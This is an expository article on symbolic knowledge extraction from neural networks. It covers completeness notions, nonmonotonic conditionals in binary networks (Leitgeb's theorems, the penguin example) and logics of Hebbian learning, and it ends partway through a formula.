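# Extracting symbolic knowledge from trained neural networks, and whether the extraction can be complete

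## What it means to recover a symbolic model of a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. Training on examples sets these strengths, which are called weights. A trained network can recognise handwriting or translate a sentence, but what it has learned is stored as a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell why it gives a particular output just by reading them. Symbolic knowledge extraction is the attempt to restate the network in a form that people and theorem provers can work with, such as if-then rules, a logical formula, an automaton (an abstract machine that moves between finitely many states), or a program.

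In *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues (2025) list several uses for logical rules: stating the safety properties a network should satisfy, making up for scarce training data, and explaining what a network does. Extraction serves the last of these. If the extracted rules match the network exactly, they also help with safety, because any property proved of the rules holds for the network too. But every extracted rule can be correct even when the rules together omit most of what the network does. Researchers use the word "completeness" for at least four different guarantees against such omissions.

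### From logical neurons to extracted rules

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as units that either fire or stay quiet, and treated the firing of a cell as a proposition, true or false. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point out that this paper, usually credited with founding the study of artificial neural networks, presented them as a kind of logical system. Giving each proposition its own neuron awkwardly requires a single "grandmother cell" for every concept. A later line of work lets a proposition stand for a whole pattern of active neurons instead. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*, date that work from 1991, when Balkenius and Gärdenfors noticed that activity spreading through a network resembles reasoning with default rules. Leitgeb proved a completeness theorem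 for such networks in 2001.

Work on extraction began separately, in the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) begins its short history with Gallant's connectionist expert systems, whose threshold units encoded conjunctions, followed by KBANN, which turned a set of expert rules into a network, trained it on data, and then searched its activation patterns for the corrected rules. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call this sequence of inserting, training and extracting the neurosymbolic cycle. Their toy example of insertion uses the rules "C if A" and "C if B" and the fact "A". Each letter gets a neuron, a constant input keeps A on, and a hidden neuron that responds to A or B switches on C. After two updates the network settles with A and C on and B off, which is what the rules imply. Training then changes the weights, and no theorem guarantees that the inserted rules survive,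 so rules have to be extracted from the trained network to find out what it now encodes. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) gave an extraction method and a proof that it is sound. According to *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), interest in extraction then dwindled and revived only when researchers began to extract rules from single modules or layers.

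### Neurons, states and formulas

A simple neuron might have three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and switches on if the sum reaches a fixed threshold. If all three weights are 1 and the threshold is 2, the neuron is on exactly when at least two inputs are on. A state of a network is a pattern of activation over its neurons. In a binary network, where each neuron is either on or off, a state is the set of neurons that are on, so a network of six neurons has 2⁶ = 64 states.

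Propositional logic builds formulas from atoms, using the signs ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". Here the atoms can be a, b and c, where a means "input a is on", and likewise for b and c. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, so three atoms allow eight interpretations. An interpretation that makes a formula true is a model of the formula. (Engineers also call the trained network a model, but in a different sense.) The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) has four models, which are the four input patterns that switch on the neuron above.

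One formula entails another when every model of the first is also a model of the second. For example, "at least two of a, b, c" entails a ∨ b, because with a and b both off, only one input remains. To derive a formula, one instead applies the axioms and inference rules of a proof system step by step, without inspecting any model. A set of formulas is consistent if no contradiction can be derived from it. Adding ¬a to "at least two" leaves a consistent set, since b and c can both be on, but adding both ¬a and ¬b makes the set inconsistent.

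A whole network can also serve as an interpretation. In a language for describing networks, with statements such as "the output is on whenever a and b are on", each statement is either true or false of a given network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of this kind, φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ concerns only the input x and ψ only the output N(x). The rule applies to the network N if it holds for every input.

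### Four questions under one name

An extracted description must first be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true of the network. The pair of rules "if a and b are on, the output is on" and "if a and c are on, the output is on" is sound for the at-least-two neuron, but it does not specify the output when b and c are on and a is off.

Extraction completeness would rule out such gaps. A description of a network is complete if every statement of the chosen language that is true of the network follows from the description. Completeness therefore depends on the language, and a description can be complete for statements about inputs and outputs but contain nothing about the neurons in between. In a closely related definition, Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive when only one function obeys them all. He avoids the older terms "fidelity" and "completeness" because authors often use them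 for agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Rules that are both correct for a network and exhaustive are extraction-complete for its input-output behaviour, because any other network that obeys them computes the same function, and so the same statements about that function are true of it.

Axiomatic completeness concerns a whole class of networks. The claim is that every statement true of all networks in the class has a derivation from a fixed list of axioms. A class small enough to treat in full is that of single threshold neurons with two inputs. Two binary inputs allow four input patterns and therefore 2⁴ = 16 conceivable functions, but a single neuron can compute only 14 of them. The missing two are "exactly one input is on" and its negation. Two laws account for the gap:

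- If the neuron is on at (1,0) and on at (0,1), then it is on at (1,1) or on at (0,0).
- If the neuron is off at (1,0) and off at (0,1), then it is off at (1,1) or off at (0,0).

To prove the upper law, call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. If the neuron is on at (1,0) and (0,1), then w₁ and w₂ are each at least t, so their sum is at least 2t. If it is also off at (0,0), where its weighted input is zero, then t is positive, so 2t exceeds t and the neuron is on at (1,1). The proof of the lower law is the same with the inequalities reversed. Neither law follows from propositional logic alone, but together with propositional logic they imply every statement about the four outputs that holds for all such neurons, so they are a complete set of axioms for the class.

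Expressive equivalence compares a class of networks with a logic: every network in the class behaves exactly as some formula prescribes, and every formula has a network that behaves as it prescribes. Single threshold neurons fail this test against propositional logic, because "exactly one input is on" is a perfectly good formula with no neuron to match. A pair that passes, in the review by d'Avila Garcez and Odense, consists of Hopfield networks and penalty logic. A Hopfield network has symmetric connections and settles into states of low "energy", a number that one computes from its weights and its current state. Penalty logic gives each sentence a weight, and the penalty of an interpretation is the total weight of the sentences that are false in it. Suppose the sentences are A with weight 3, A → B with weight 1, and ¬B with weight 2. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the penalty is

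3(1 − A) + A(1 − B) + 2B = 3 − 2A + 2B − AB.

Apart from the constant, this is the energy of a two-neuron Hopfield network with a connection of strength 1 between A and B, a bias of 2 towards switching A on and a bias of 2 towards keeping B off. The lowest penalty, 1, occurs with A on and B off, so penalty logic selects that interpretation. A larger network, however, can settle in a local minimum, whereas penalty logic always selects the lowest penalty overall. This equivalence comes with a method for translating between networks and formulas, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that a proof of one-to-one correspondence need not provide one.

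People also call an explanation complete when it leaves out nothing important. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* lists the four criteria early researchers used to judge extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network agree, is the closest of these to completeness, but it is measured on a sample. What counts as important also depends on the purpose. A doctor may be content with rules that cover the usual patients, while someone looking for a hidden trigger cares about the rare input that a sample misses. No theorem settles whether an explanation leaves out anything important, although a proof of extraction completeness for a suitable language would make the question much less pressing.

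### Why axiomatic completeness amounts to building networks

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, describe completeness as equivalent to "model building", by which they mean constructing a network that obeys a given set of logical constraints. Counterexamples connect deriving theorems to constructing networks, because a logic is complete if every formula it cannot derive fails in some network.

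Axiomatic completeness means that any statement true of every network satisfying a set of constraints Γ can be derived from Γ. This holds if, for every consistent set of statements, we can build a network that satisfies it. To see why, suppose that a statement φ cannot be derived from Γ. Then Γ and ¬φ are consistent together, because if they led to a contradiction, φ could be derived from Γ alone. Some network therefore satisfies both Γ and ¬φ, so φ is not true of every network that satisfies Γ.

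The converse is easier to prove. If no network satisfies Γ, then it is vacuously true that every network satisfying Γ also satisfies a contradiction. If the axioms are complete, that contradiction can be derived from Γ, so Γ is inconsistent. Completeness therefore implies that every consistent Γ has a network that satisfies it.

For two-input neurons, "on at (1,0)" cannot be derived from "on at (1,1)" using the two laws, so by the argument there must be a neuron that is on at (1,1) and off at (1,0). A neuron with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 meets both conditions. For larger classes, most of the mathematical work is in constructing the network.

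The equivalence also needs a notion of truth that fits the notion of consistency. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* a formula denotes a set of neurons and is true of a network when that set contains every neuron. Each atom must denote at least one neuron. So ¬p is true of no network, because that would require the atom p to denote no neurons, yet no contradiction is derivable from ¬p. Taken literally, then, the definitions make model building fail for the set {¬p}. Requiring truth at one chosen neuron instead of at every neuron removes this particular obstacle.

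None of this extracts anything from an already trained network. A trained two-input neuron computes one of 14 functions, and the two laws hold for all 14, so a person has to examine the weights or try the inputs to find out which function it computes. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) make the corresponding point about soundness in the slides of their AAAI talk on *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* They say that sound rules give high-level properties of all networks of a certain architecture but do not explain a particular network's behaviour. On completeness, the slides contain only the question of building a network to satisfy given constraints.

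Axioms for a class can still reduce the number of tests an extractor has to run. If a two-input neuron is on at (1,0), on at (0,1) and off at (0,0), the extractor can derive that it is on at (1,1) without running it. If the neuron were off at all three, the axioms would not determine its output at (1,1), and the extractor would need a fourth test. In general, axioms let an extractor infer whatever the architecture implies from its observations, but those observations have to come from the network.

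### A complete description that nobody can use

A single finite network with binary inputs and outputs can always be described completely by running it on every possible input and recording the results. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, works with networks of this kind, where the output counts as 1 when it reaches a threshold and the internal weights are unrestricted. Such an output is a Boolean function of the inputs, so some propositional formula has the same truth table. One can be built by writing a conjunction for each row where the output is 1, using the atoms for inputs that are 1 and the negations of the atoms for inputs that are 0, and then joining these conjunctions with "or". Every true statement about the network's inputs and outputs follows from the resulting description, because the table gives the output for every input.

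Aravanis trained a network with three inputs and 100 hidden neurons to output 1 when at least two inputs are 1. At the first of the four stages he reports, the network output 1 on all eight rows of the truth table. It then matched a ∨ b ∨ c, later a ∨ b, and finally (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c), which is correct on every row. That last formula also describes a single neuron with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, so it doesn't show how the 100 hidden neurons compute the output. A table of how each state leads to the next would also describe the inside of a binary network, but it needs one row for each state of the whole network instead of one for each combination of input values.

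His other example has 100 inputs, the black or white pixels of a 10-by-10 image, and the network must tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. The truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that filled in a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years. Aravanis trained the network on 30 images, and it classified 29 of them correctly. A set of extracted rules that agreed with the network on all 30 would have a measured fidelity of 100 per cent, but would have been checked against only 30 rows of the table. Most of the other rows are random speckle that no one would take for a digit. A user may decide that those rows don't matter, but the formal definition includes them.

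*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* holds that extracting rules after ordinary training brings an "irreducible fidelity gap", unlike networks that can be read exactly as formulas. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, a truth table is an exact description, so the gap can be closed in principle. It arises because the description must also be one that someone can find and read. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) observes that an exact symbolic description may contain too many rules to understand. The computation needed to find one is a further difficulty.

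Since a symbolic model always exists in this simple case, the useful questions are which language and vocabulary to use and how large the resulting model is. The choice of language alone can change the size enormously. Consider a neuron that is on when at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on. Wurm's catalogue of rule types includes "M-of-N" rules, which count how many conditions hold, and these can describe the neuron with one short rule for "on" and another for "off". If the rules are instead conjunctions joined by "or", the same function needs a separate conjunction for every choice of 50 inputs out of 100, roughly 10²⁹ of them. When a network takes real numbers as inputs, no finite table can list every input, so Wurm's rules describe regions of the input space, using either intervals for single inputs or half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary.

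Vocabulary is harder to settle by calculation. The atoms in Aravanis's digit example are pixels, so a formula over them can be complete without containing any term for a stroke or a loop. Schultz Kisby and colleagues let their atoms stand for features of the outside world that the analyst knows in advance, and their example is the set of neurons that represents the colour pink. Somebody has to decide which activation patterns represent pink, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense caution that without a principled way to make such assignments, every network would represent all possible logical knowledge.

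## Binary networks as models of a logic of defaults

Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop the assumption, although they still think that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call reasoning that lacks it nonmonotonic. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) studies such reasoning through conditionals of the form "if α, normally β", written α ⇒ β below. The conclusion β is a default, which further information can overturn.

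Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, applied the same idea to networks. They treated the input pattern as the premise and read the conclusions from the pattern where activity settles. Leitgeb proved in 2001 that, for binary networks without cycles, this reading yields a logic that exactly matches one of those Kraus and colleagues had described. Schultz Kisby and colleagues also build on a later chapter by Leitgeb, *Neural Network Models of Conditionals* (2018).

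### The penguin network

In a simple example, three neurons called penguin, bird and fly each have a threshold of 1. The connections from penguin to bird and from bird to fly have weight 1, and the connection from penguin to fly has weight −2. Switching on bird sends 1 to fly, which reaches its threshold and turns on. Switching on penguin also activates bird, but fly then receives 1 from bird and −2 from penguin. The total is −1, so fly stays off.

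For any set S of neurons, Prop(S) is the set of neurons eventually active when the neurons in S are switched on. Schultz Kisby and colleagues define it layer by layer. A neuron with no incoming connections belongs to Prop(S) only if it belongs to S. Any other neuron belongs to Prop(S) if it is in S, or if the weights from its active predecessors add up to the threshold. Neurons in S stay on throughout, whatever inhibition they receive. The penguin network has eight states, and propagation takes them to the following results:

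| Switched on | Active in the end |
|---|---|
| nothing | nothing |
| fly | fly |
| bird | bird, fly |
| penguin | penguin, bird |
| bird, fly | bird, fly |
| penguin, bird | penguin, bird |
| penguin, fly | penguin, bird, fly |
| penguin, bird, fly | penguin, bird, fly |

The network satisfies A ⇒ B when Prop(A) contains every neuron in the pattern B. It therefore satisfies bird ⇒ fly and penguin ⇒ bird, but not penguin ∧ bird ⇒ fly. Adding the premise penguin to bird removes the conclusion fly, so the conditional is not monotonic. Chaining also fails, because the network satisfies penguin ⇒ bird and bird ⇒ fly but not penguin ⇒ fly. The negative weight causes both failures. In a network with only positive weights, extra input can activate more neurons but cannot deactivate any.

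### Why a larger pattern carries more information

The containment runs in the opposite direction from propositional logic, where a stronger formula has fewer models. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* (Leitgeb, 2003) explains this with two neurons, one that turns on for red objects and one that turns on for large objects. A large red object activates both, so the pattern for "red and large" is the union of the patterns for "red" and "large". A state carries the information in a formula when the formula's whole pattern is active in that state.

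A larger pattern fits fewer states. In the penguin network, four of the eight states include bird, but only two include both bird and fly, so "bird and fly" is the stronger description. A settled state supports every description whose pattern it contains. Balkenius and Gärdenfors define the same ordering for neurons with any activity between 0 and 1. One pattern has "greater informational content" than another if every neuron is at least as active in the first as in the second, and the conjunction of two patterns gives each neuron the higher of its two activities.

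Inactive neurons are harder to interpret. If activating penguin leaves fly inactive, that alone does not represent the conclusion that penguins don't fly, because the conclusion needs its own pattern. Leitgeb proposes using the complement of fly's pattern, so "not fly" has the pattern {penguin, bird}. Prop(penguin) contains both neurons, so penguin ⇒ ¬fly is true. The same method makes bird ⇒ ¬penguin true.

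These are the answers one would want, but treating "not" as complement causes a problem for "or". If "and" is union and "not" is complement, then "or" has to be the overlap of two patterns. The patterns {bird} and {penguin} do not overlap, so "bird or penguin" is assigned the empty pattern and counts as true in every state, even with all three neurons off. Balkenius and Gärdenfors caution that the complement only marks a lack of positive information. Leitgeb concedes that his clauses for "or" and "not" are less well motivated than his clause for "and", and that he adopted them mainly to obtain a theorem.

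### Six rules that every acyclic network obeys

Leitgeb's 2001 theorem concerns the six-rule system that Kraus and colleagues call CL, for "loop-cumulative". In the table, → and ↔ stand for strict (exceptionless) background facts, such as that all penguins are birds.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | α ⇒ α | Every premise is one of its own conclusions. |
| Left Equivalence | from α ↔ β and α ⇒ γ, infer β ⇒ γ | Equivalent premises have the same conclusions. |
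| Right Weakening | from α → β and γ ⇒ α, infer γ ⇒ β | Whatever a conclusion strictly implies is also a conclusion. |
| Cautious Cut | from α ∧ β ⇒ γ and α ⇒ β, infer α ⇒ γ | A premise that the others already lead to is dispensable. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | from α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, infer α ∧ β ⇒ γ | Adding a conclusion to the premises loses no other conclusion. |
| Loop | from α₀ ⇒ α₁, …, αⱼ₋₁ ⇒ αⱼ and αⱼ ⇒ α₀, infer αᵣ ⇒ αₛ for any r and s | Formulas that lead to one another in a circle all lead to each other. |

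Cautious Monotonicity lets one add fly to bird, because bird ⇒ fly, and the two rows of the propagation table end in the same state. It does not let one add penguin, because bird does not lead to penguin, and adding penguin turns fly off. By Cautious Cut, since penguin ⇒ bird, anything that follows from penguin and bird together also follows from penguin alone, and again the rows agree. So if one run shows that penguin does not lead to fly, penguin and bird together cannot lead to it either.

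Both cautious rules rest on one property of propagation. If S′ contains S and lies inside Prop(S), then Prop(S′) = Prop(S). The extra neurons in S′ would have turned on anyway, so activating them directly doesn't change the final set of active neurons.

Loop is harder to prove, and the proof uses the fact that the network has no cycles. Suppose there are several patterns, each contained in the result of propagating the one before it, with the first contained in the result of propagating the last. A neuron with no incoming connections is on after propagation only if it was in the starting pattern, so if it belongs to one pattern, it also belongs to the one before. Applying this step around the circle shows that it belongs to all of them. All the runs therefore agree on the bottom layer, and each neuron in the next layer receives the same input in every run. If that input reaches the threshold,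 the neuron is on in every run. Otherwise, it is on only in runs where it was in the starting pattern, and the argument for the bottom layer applies again. Repeating this for each layer shows that all the runs end in the same state.

In a network with cycles, the outcome can depend on timing. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give an example with four neurons, here called a, b, c and d, in which all connections run both ways. Neurons a and d excite each other, a also excites b, d also excites c, and b and c strongly inhibit each other. Starting from a, neuron b comes on before d has had time to activate c, and b then keeps c off. Starting from d, neuron c comes on first and keeps b off. So a and d lead to each other but have different conclusions, which the cautious rules forbid. In their simulations the problem disappeared when the effect of excitation faded as a neuron neared full activity and the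 effect of inhibition faded as it neared zero, but they had no proof for networks of that kind.

### Building a network from its conditionals

Leitgeb's theorem establishes both soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the conditionals true of any acyclic binary network obey the six rules, provided that the formulas receive patterns as described above. Completeness means that if a consistent set of conditionals over finitely many atoms obeys the rules, some network satisfies exactly the conditionals in that set.

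The proof uses inhibition nets, which have no weights. In these nets, a neuron can excite another neuron or block a connection between two others. A penguin neuron that blocks the connection from bird to fly gives the same eight results as the weight of −2. As Schultz Kisby and colleagues report, Leitgeb also proved that inhibition nets and binary feedforward networks have the same propagation behaviour, so the theorem also holds for networks with weights.

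The construction starts from a result of Kraus and colleagues. For every set of conditionals that obeys the rules, there is a finite collection of situations, some more normal than others, which reproduces the set. The conditional α ⇒ β belongs to the set exactly when β holds in all the most normal situations where α holds. (In CL one situation can stand for several possible worlds, and a formula holds in it if it is true in all of them.) Leitgeb turns the situations into a network, and with weights in place of his blocked connections the steps are these:

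1. Give each situation a neuron, and add a bias neuron, which is always on.
2. Let the pattern of a formula consist of the bias neuron and the neurons of all situations where the formula fails. An active neuron thus marks a situation as ruled out.
3. Connect the neurons so that each comes on unless the neurons of all more normal situations are on. If there are k more normal situations, a weight of k from the bias neuron, a weight of −1 from each of the k neurons and a threshold of 1 will do this. A neuron with no more normal situation gets no incoming connections.
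4. Switch on the pattern of α and let the network settle. The neurons still off are those of the most normal situations where α holds.
5. Check whether the active neurons include the pattern of β. They do if β holds in every situation whose neuron is still off, which is the condition for α ⇒ β.

Step 4 is the main step of the proof. If α fails in a situation, that situation's neuron belongs to the input and stays on. If a situation is among the most normal where α holds, then α fails in every more normal situation, so the neurons for those situations are all on and its own neuron stays off. If α holds in a situation that is not among the most normal where α holds, at least one situation that is more normal has its neuron off, so its own neuron comes on.

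Suppose, for example, that everything under discussion is a bird, and that there are three situations, from most to least normal: an ordinary bird that flies, a penguin that doesn't fly, and a penguin that flies. Each situation has a neuron that rules it out when on. With no input beyond the bias neuron, the ordinary bird's neuron stays off and the other two come on. Only the ordinary bird is left, so birds normally fly. The input "penguin" switches on the ordinary bird's neuron. The flightless penguin's neuron then stays off and the flying penguin's comes on, so the conclusion is that the penguin doesn't fly.

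The same network distinguishes two sentences that Kraus and colleagues warn against confusing. "If it is a penguin, it normally flies" is false of the network, while "Normally, if it is a penguin then it flies" is vacuously true, because the animal normally isn't a penguin.

This proof builds a network from a given set of conditionals, without training data. The result is very different from the penguin network above, because its neurons represent excluded situations and do not separately detect birds or flight. Nothing in the construction keeps the number of situations small, and ten atoms already allow 1,024 possible worlds.

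### Cycles, disjunction and a translation into programs

In 2003 Leitgeb extended the result to all five systems of Kraus and colleagues, matching each with a class of networks. Dropping Loop gives system C, which matches networks that may contain cycles, provided that, for every formula, the network reaches the same stable state from any starting point while the formula's pattern stays switched on. The four-neuron network fails this condition because, when a is switched on, it could settle with either b or c active. Networks without inhibition match one of the two monotonic systems, CM or M, depending on how one interprets "or" and "not".

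System P adds a rule called Or: if α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ, then α ∨ β ⇒ γ. The penguin network breaks this rule if the pattern for "α or β" is the overlap of the patterns for α and β. Bird ⇒ fly and fly ⇒ fly both hold, but bird ∨ fly ⇒ fly fails because the pattern for "bird or fly" is empty and nothing propagates from it. Leitgeb's theorem for P therefore requires networks in which switching on more of the meaningful neurons never activates a further meaningful neuron, though there may be auxiliary neurons without a meaning between them. He also gives a condition on the wiring alone that is sufficient for the Or rule but not necessary.

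The 2003 paper also contains a method that starts from a given network. It translates any finite inhibition net into a logic program, with one rule for each excitatory connection and the blocking neurons as exceptions. The penguin network becomes two rules:

- bird if penguin
- fly if bird and not penguin

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive the atom. When the active inputs are added as facts, the program's consequences are exactly the neurons in Prop, for all eight states. Leitgeb proved that this holds for every acyclic inhibition net. By the definitions used so far, the program is a sound and complete extraction of how activity propagates, and it is about as large as the network. However, its atoms are single neurons. Leitgeb notes that when concepts correspond to patterns spread over many neurons, it will generally be impossible to attach any content to a single connection.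 The program for such a network would still be correct, but its rules would not be about concepts such as birds or penguins.

### Graded activations and the MONK's problems

Most trained networks have neurons that are active to a degree. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) represent such neurons with weighted statements about what is typical. In their example, the typical properties of a bird are flying (weight 20), having wings (50) and having feathers (50). Reddy has all three and scores 120 as a bird, while Opus, who has wings and feathers but can't fly, scores 100. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs in the same way.

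They turn each neuron into a concept, and an input belongs to that concept to the degree that it activates the neuron. A connection from one neuron to another becomes a weighted statement about the receiving neuron. For the penguin network, the statements are "typical flyers are birds" with weight 1, "typical flyers are penguins" with weight −2 and "typical birds are penguins" with weight 1. The last one sounds wrong in English, but it means only that being a penguin counts in favour of being a bird. When degrees can take any value from 0 to 1, the solutions of the resulting equations are the network's stationary states, which further updates leave unchanged.

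Reasoning with infinitely many degrees can be undecidable in logics of this family, so Giordano and Theseider Dupré round every activation to the nearest of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. They then ask whether typical C's satisfy D, where the typical C's are the inputs that belong to C to the highest degree. They wrote the search for counterexamples as a logic program and proved that it finds one exactly when the rounded network has one. This shows that the reasoning procedure is complete, but not that every set of conditionals obeying certain rules has a network, which Leitgeb's theorem shows for binary networks. They also proved that the general problem is in a complexity class one level above NP.

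They tested the program on two small networks trained on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tasks about robots with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. One network, with 17 binary inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, had to accept robots whose jacket is red or whose head and body have the same shape. The program confirmed in under ten seconds that typical accepted robots satisfy this rule, at each of the four levels of rounding they tried. It correctly rejected two stricter rules, each missing one of the alternatives. The program could also describe hidden neurons. The robots that most activate one of them have a red jacket, or have neither a round head nor a round body.

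The other network had learned from data with some wrong labels, and it rejected a few robots that it should have accepted. With the values 0 and 1, the statement "typical rejected robots violate the rule" was false, as expected, but with six values it was true. The wrongly rejected robots must have produced a slightly higher output than the other rejected robots, so they no longer counted as typical. A typicality statement can thus be true of a network that makes mistakes, and a user who cares about rare failures would have to ask about all rejected inputs.

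These networks are also small enough to check by brute force. The six features allow only 432 robots, and because the networks are feedforward, a robot's features determine the activity of every other neuron. The weighted statements reproduce the network's behaviour completely, up to rounding, but only by copying its weights one by one. With every input connected to every hidden neuron, the first network would need 58 statements, counting the biases. In practice, a person can read only the answers to particular questions that someone has thought to ask.

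### Reading the conditionals off a trained network

Like the two laws for two-input neurons, the six rules can't be used to distinguish between networks in their class. If the weight from penguin to fly were 0 instead of −2, penguins would fly in the model, but the network would still obey all six rules.

Running the network does reveal the difference, and a single run settles every conditional with the same premise. The penguin network has 64 conditionals from one pattern to another, of which 35 are true, and eight runs settle them all. With the help of the rules, five runs are enough, starting from the empty pattern, fly, bird, penguin, and penguin with fly. The results for bird with fly and for penguin with bird follow from the cautious rules, and the pattern with all three neurons on needs no run because there are no more neurons to activate. The resulting list is complete for conditionals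 between patterns, but each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns, and further training can change the weights and therefore the list.

In practice a user would run the network only on the patterns that matter. The conditional bird ⇒ fly describes only what happens when bird is switched on and nothing else is. Cautious Monotonicity extends the result to inputs that also include neurons the network would have activated anyway. The result doesn't extend to bird with penguin, which produces a different one. An image or a sentence given to a real network nearly always contains more than the tested pattern, and each addition could change the result, as penguin does.

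## Networks that learn by Hebb's rule

A list of conditionals read off a network goes out of date as soon as the weights change. But for one simple form of Hebbian learning, one can work out the new list from the old one and a diagram of the connections, without running the retrained network. Schultz Kisby and colleagues proved the theorem behind this in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?* and used it to obtain a completeness result for a logic with formulas about learning. That result depends on an assumption that they did not prove and that is false if taken literally.

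### The rule and the puffin

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when two connected nerve cells are repeatedly active together, the connection between them grows stronger. In the simplest version for artificial networks, the weight from neuron m to neuron n changes by

ΔW(m, n) = η · xₘ · xₙ,

where xₘ and xₙ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and η is a fixed number called the learning rate. The weight therefore rises by η if both neurons are active and otherwise stays as it is. Backpropagation, the method behind most modern networks, compares the output with a correct answer and adjusts each weight according to its share in the error. Hebb's rule uses no correct answers, and it never lowers a weight.

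The network learns a pattern S by activating S, letting the activity spread, and then strengthening every connection between two neurons in Prop(S). If the activity did not spread first, no connection beyond the input layer would be strengthened.

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning*, a conference poster, illustrate the effect with puffins. These birds fly, but they share so many features with penguins that a network which keeps observing them ends up classifying penguins as flyers too. A fourth neuron is enough to reproduce this in the penguin network. Let puffin have a connection of weight 1 to bird and one of weight 0 to fly, and let the learning rate be 1. Switching on puffin activates bird, which activates fly, so Prop(puffin) = {puffin, bird, fly}. Three connections join these neurons, and each repetition of the rule adds 1 to all three:

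| | Before | After 1 repetition | After 2 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puffin to bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| puffin to fly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| bird to fly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| penguin to bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| penguin to fly | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total input to fly when penguin is switched on | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

After one repetition, penguin still leaves fly off. After two, the input to fly reaches the threshold of 1 and penguin activates it, so the network has lost its exception for penguins even though it was never shown a penguin. The weights keep growing after that, but the final state reached from each starting pattern no longer changes.

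### Two axioms for a single update

The same three researchers had begun with a single application of the rule. Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022), in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, added an operator to the logic of conditionals, so that a formula could describe the network after one update. They offered a list of axioms as sound and left completeness open. Most of the list concerns what learning leaves alone. The two axioms that they call key concern propagation. If the network learns A once and one then switches on B, they amount to the following, with Prop⁺ for propagation after the update:

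- No Surprises: Prop⁺(B) contains everything in Prop(B).
- Typicality Preservation: Prop⁺(B) contains nothing outside Prop(A) ∪ Prop(B).

Learning would thus never make the network lose a conclusion, and any conclusion it gained for B would be one it already had for A. The puffin network satisfies both axioms, since "penguin" gains only "fly", which "puffin" already activates.

Neither axiom holds in general, and an example in the 2022 paper contradicts No Surprises. The network at first classifies both birds and penguins as flying. It then learns from an orca, a zebra and a panda, which do not fly but are black and white like penguins. Each update strengthens the connection from a neuron for this shared colouring to a hidden neuron that inhibits the output for flying. After all three, penguin activates the hidden neuron and the output stays off. Kisby and colleagues reasonably present this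 as the correction of a mistake, but Prop(penguin) has lost a neuron, which the axiom forbids. Higher weights don't always mean more activity, because a stronger connection can activate a neuron that inhibits others.

A small addition to the puffin network, not discussed in the paper, violates Typicality Preservation. The added neuron receives ½ from penguin and ½ from fly, and the learning rate is set to 2 so that a single update makes penguin activate fly. Before the update, puffin activates fly but not penguin, and penguin does not activate fly, so the new neuron never receives more than ½. After the update, penguin activates fly, so the two inputs together reach the threshold and the new neuron turns on, although it was in neither Prop(puffin) nor Prop(penguin) before. So the soundness theorem of 2022 is wrong as stated for networks with negative weights.

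### Learning until nothing changes

In 2024 Schultz Kisby and colleagues replaced the single update with a repeated one, written Hebb*, which applies the rule to the same pattern until further repetitions no longer change where activity ends. Their networks are binary, finite and acyclic, and all neurons share the same threshold. Several of the axioms below also need this threshold to be positive, since otherwise neurons would turn on without input. A neuron's layer is the length of the longest path to it from a neuron without incoming connections.

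The unusual assumption is that every neuron must have a connection to every neuron in every later layer, not just the next one. Adding the missing connections with weight 0 doesn't change propagation, but learning then moves their weights away from 0. In the puffin network, for example, the connection from puffin to fly ends up with a weight of 9.

The number of repetitions comes from a formula. For each neuron, add up its negative incoming weights, and let w be the lowest of these sums. With |N| neurons and a threshold of t, the number is

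(t − |N| · w) / η, rounded up, and at least 1.

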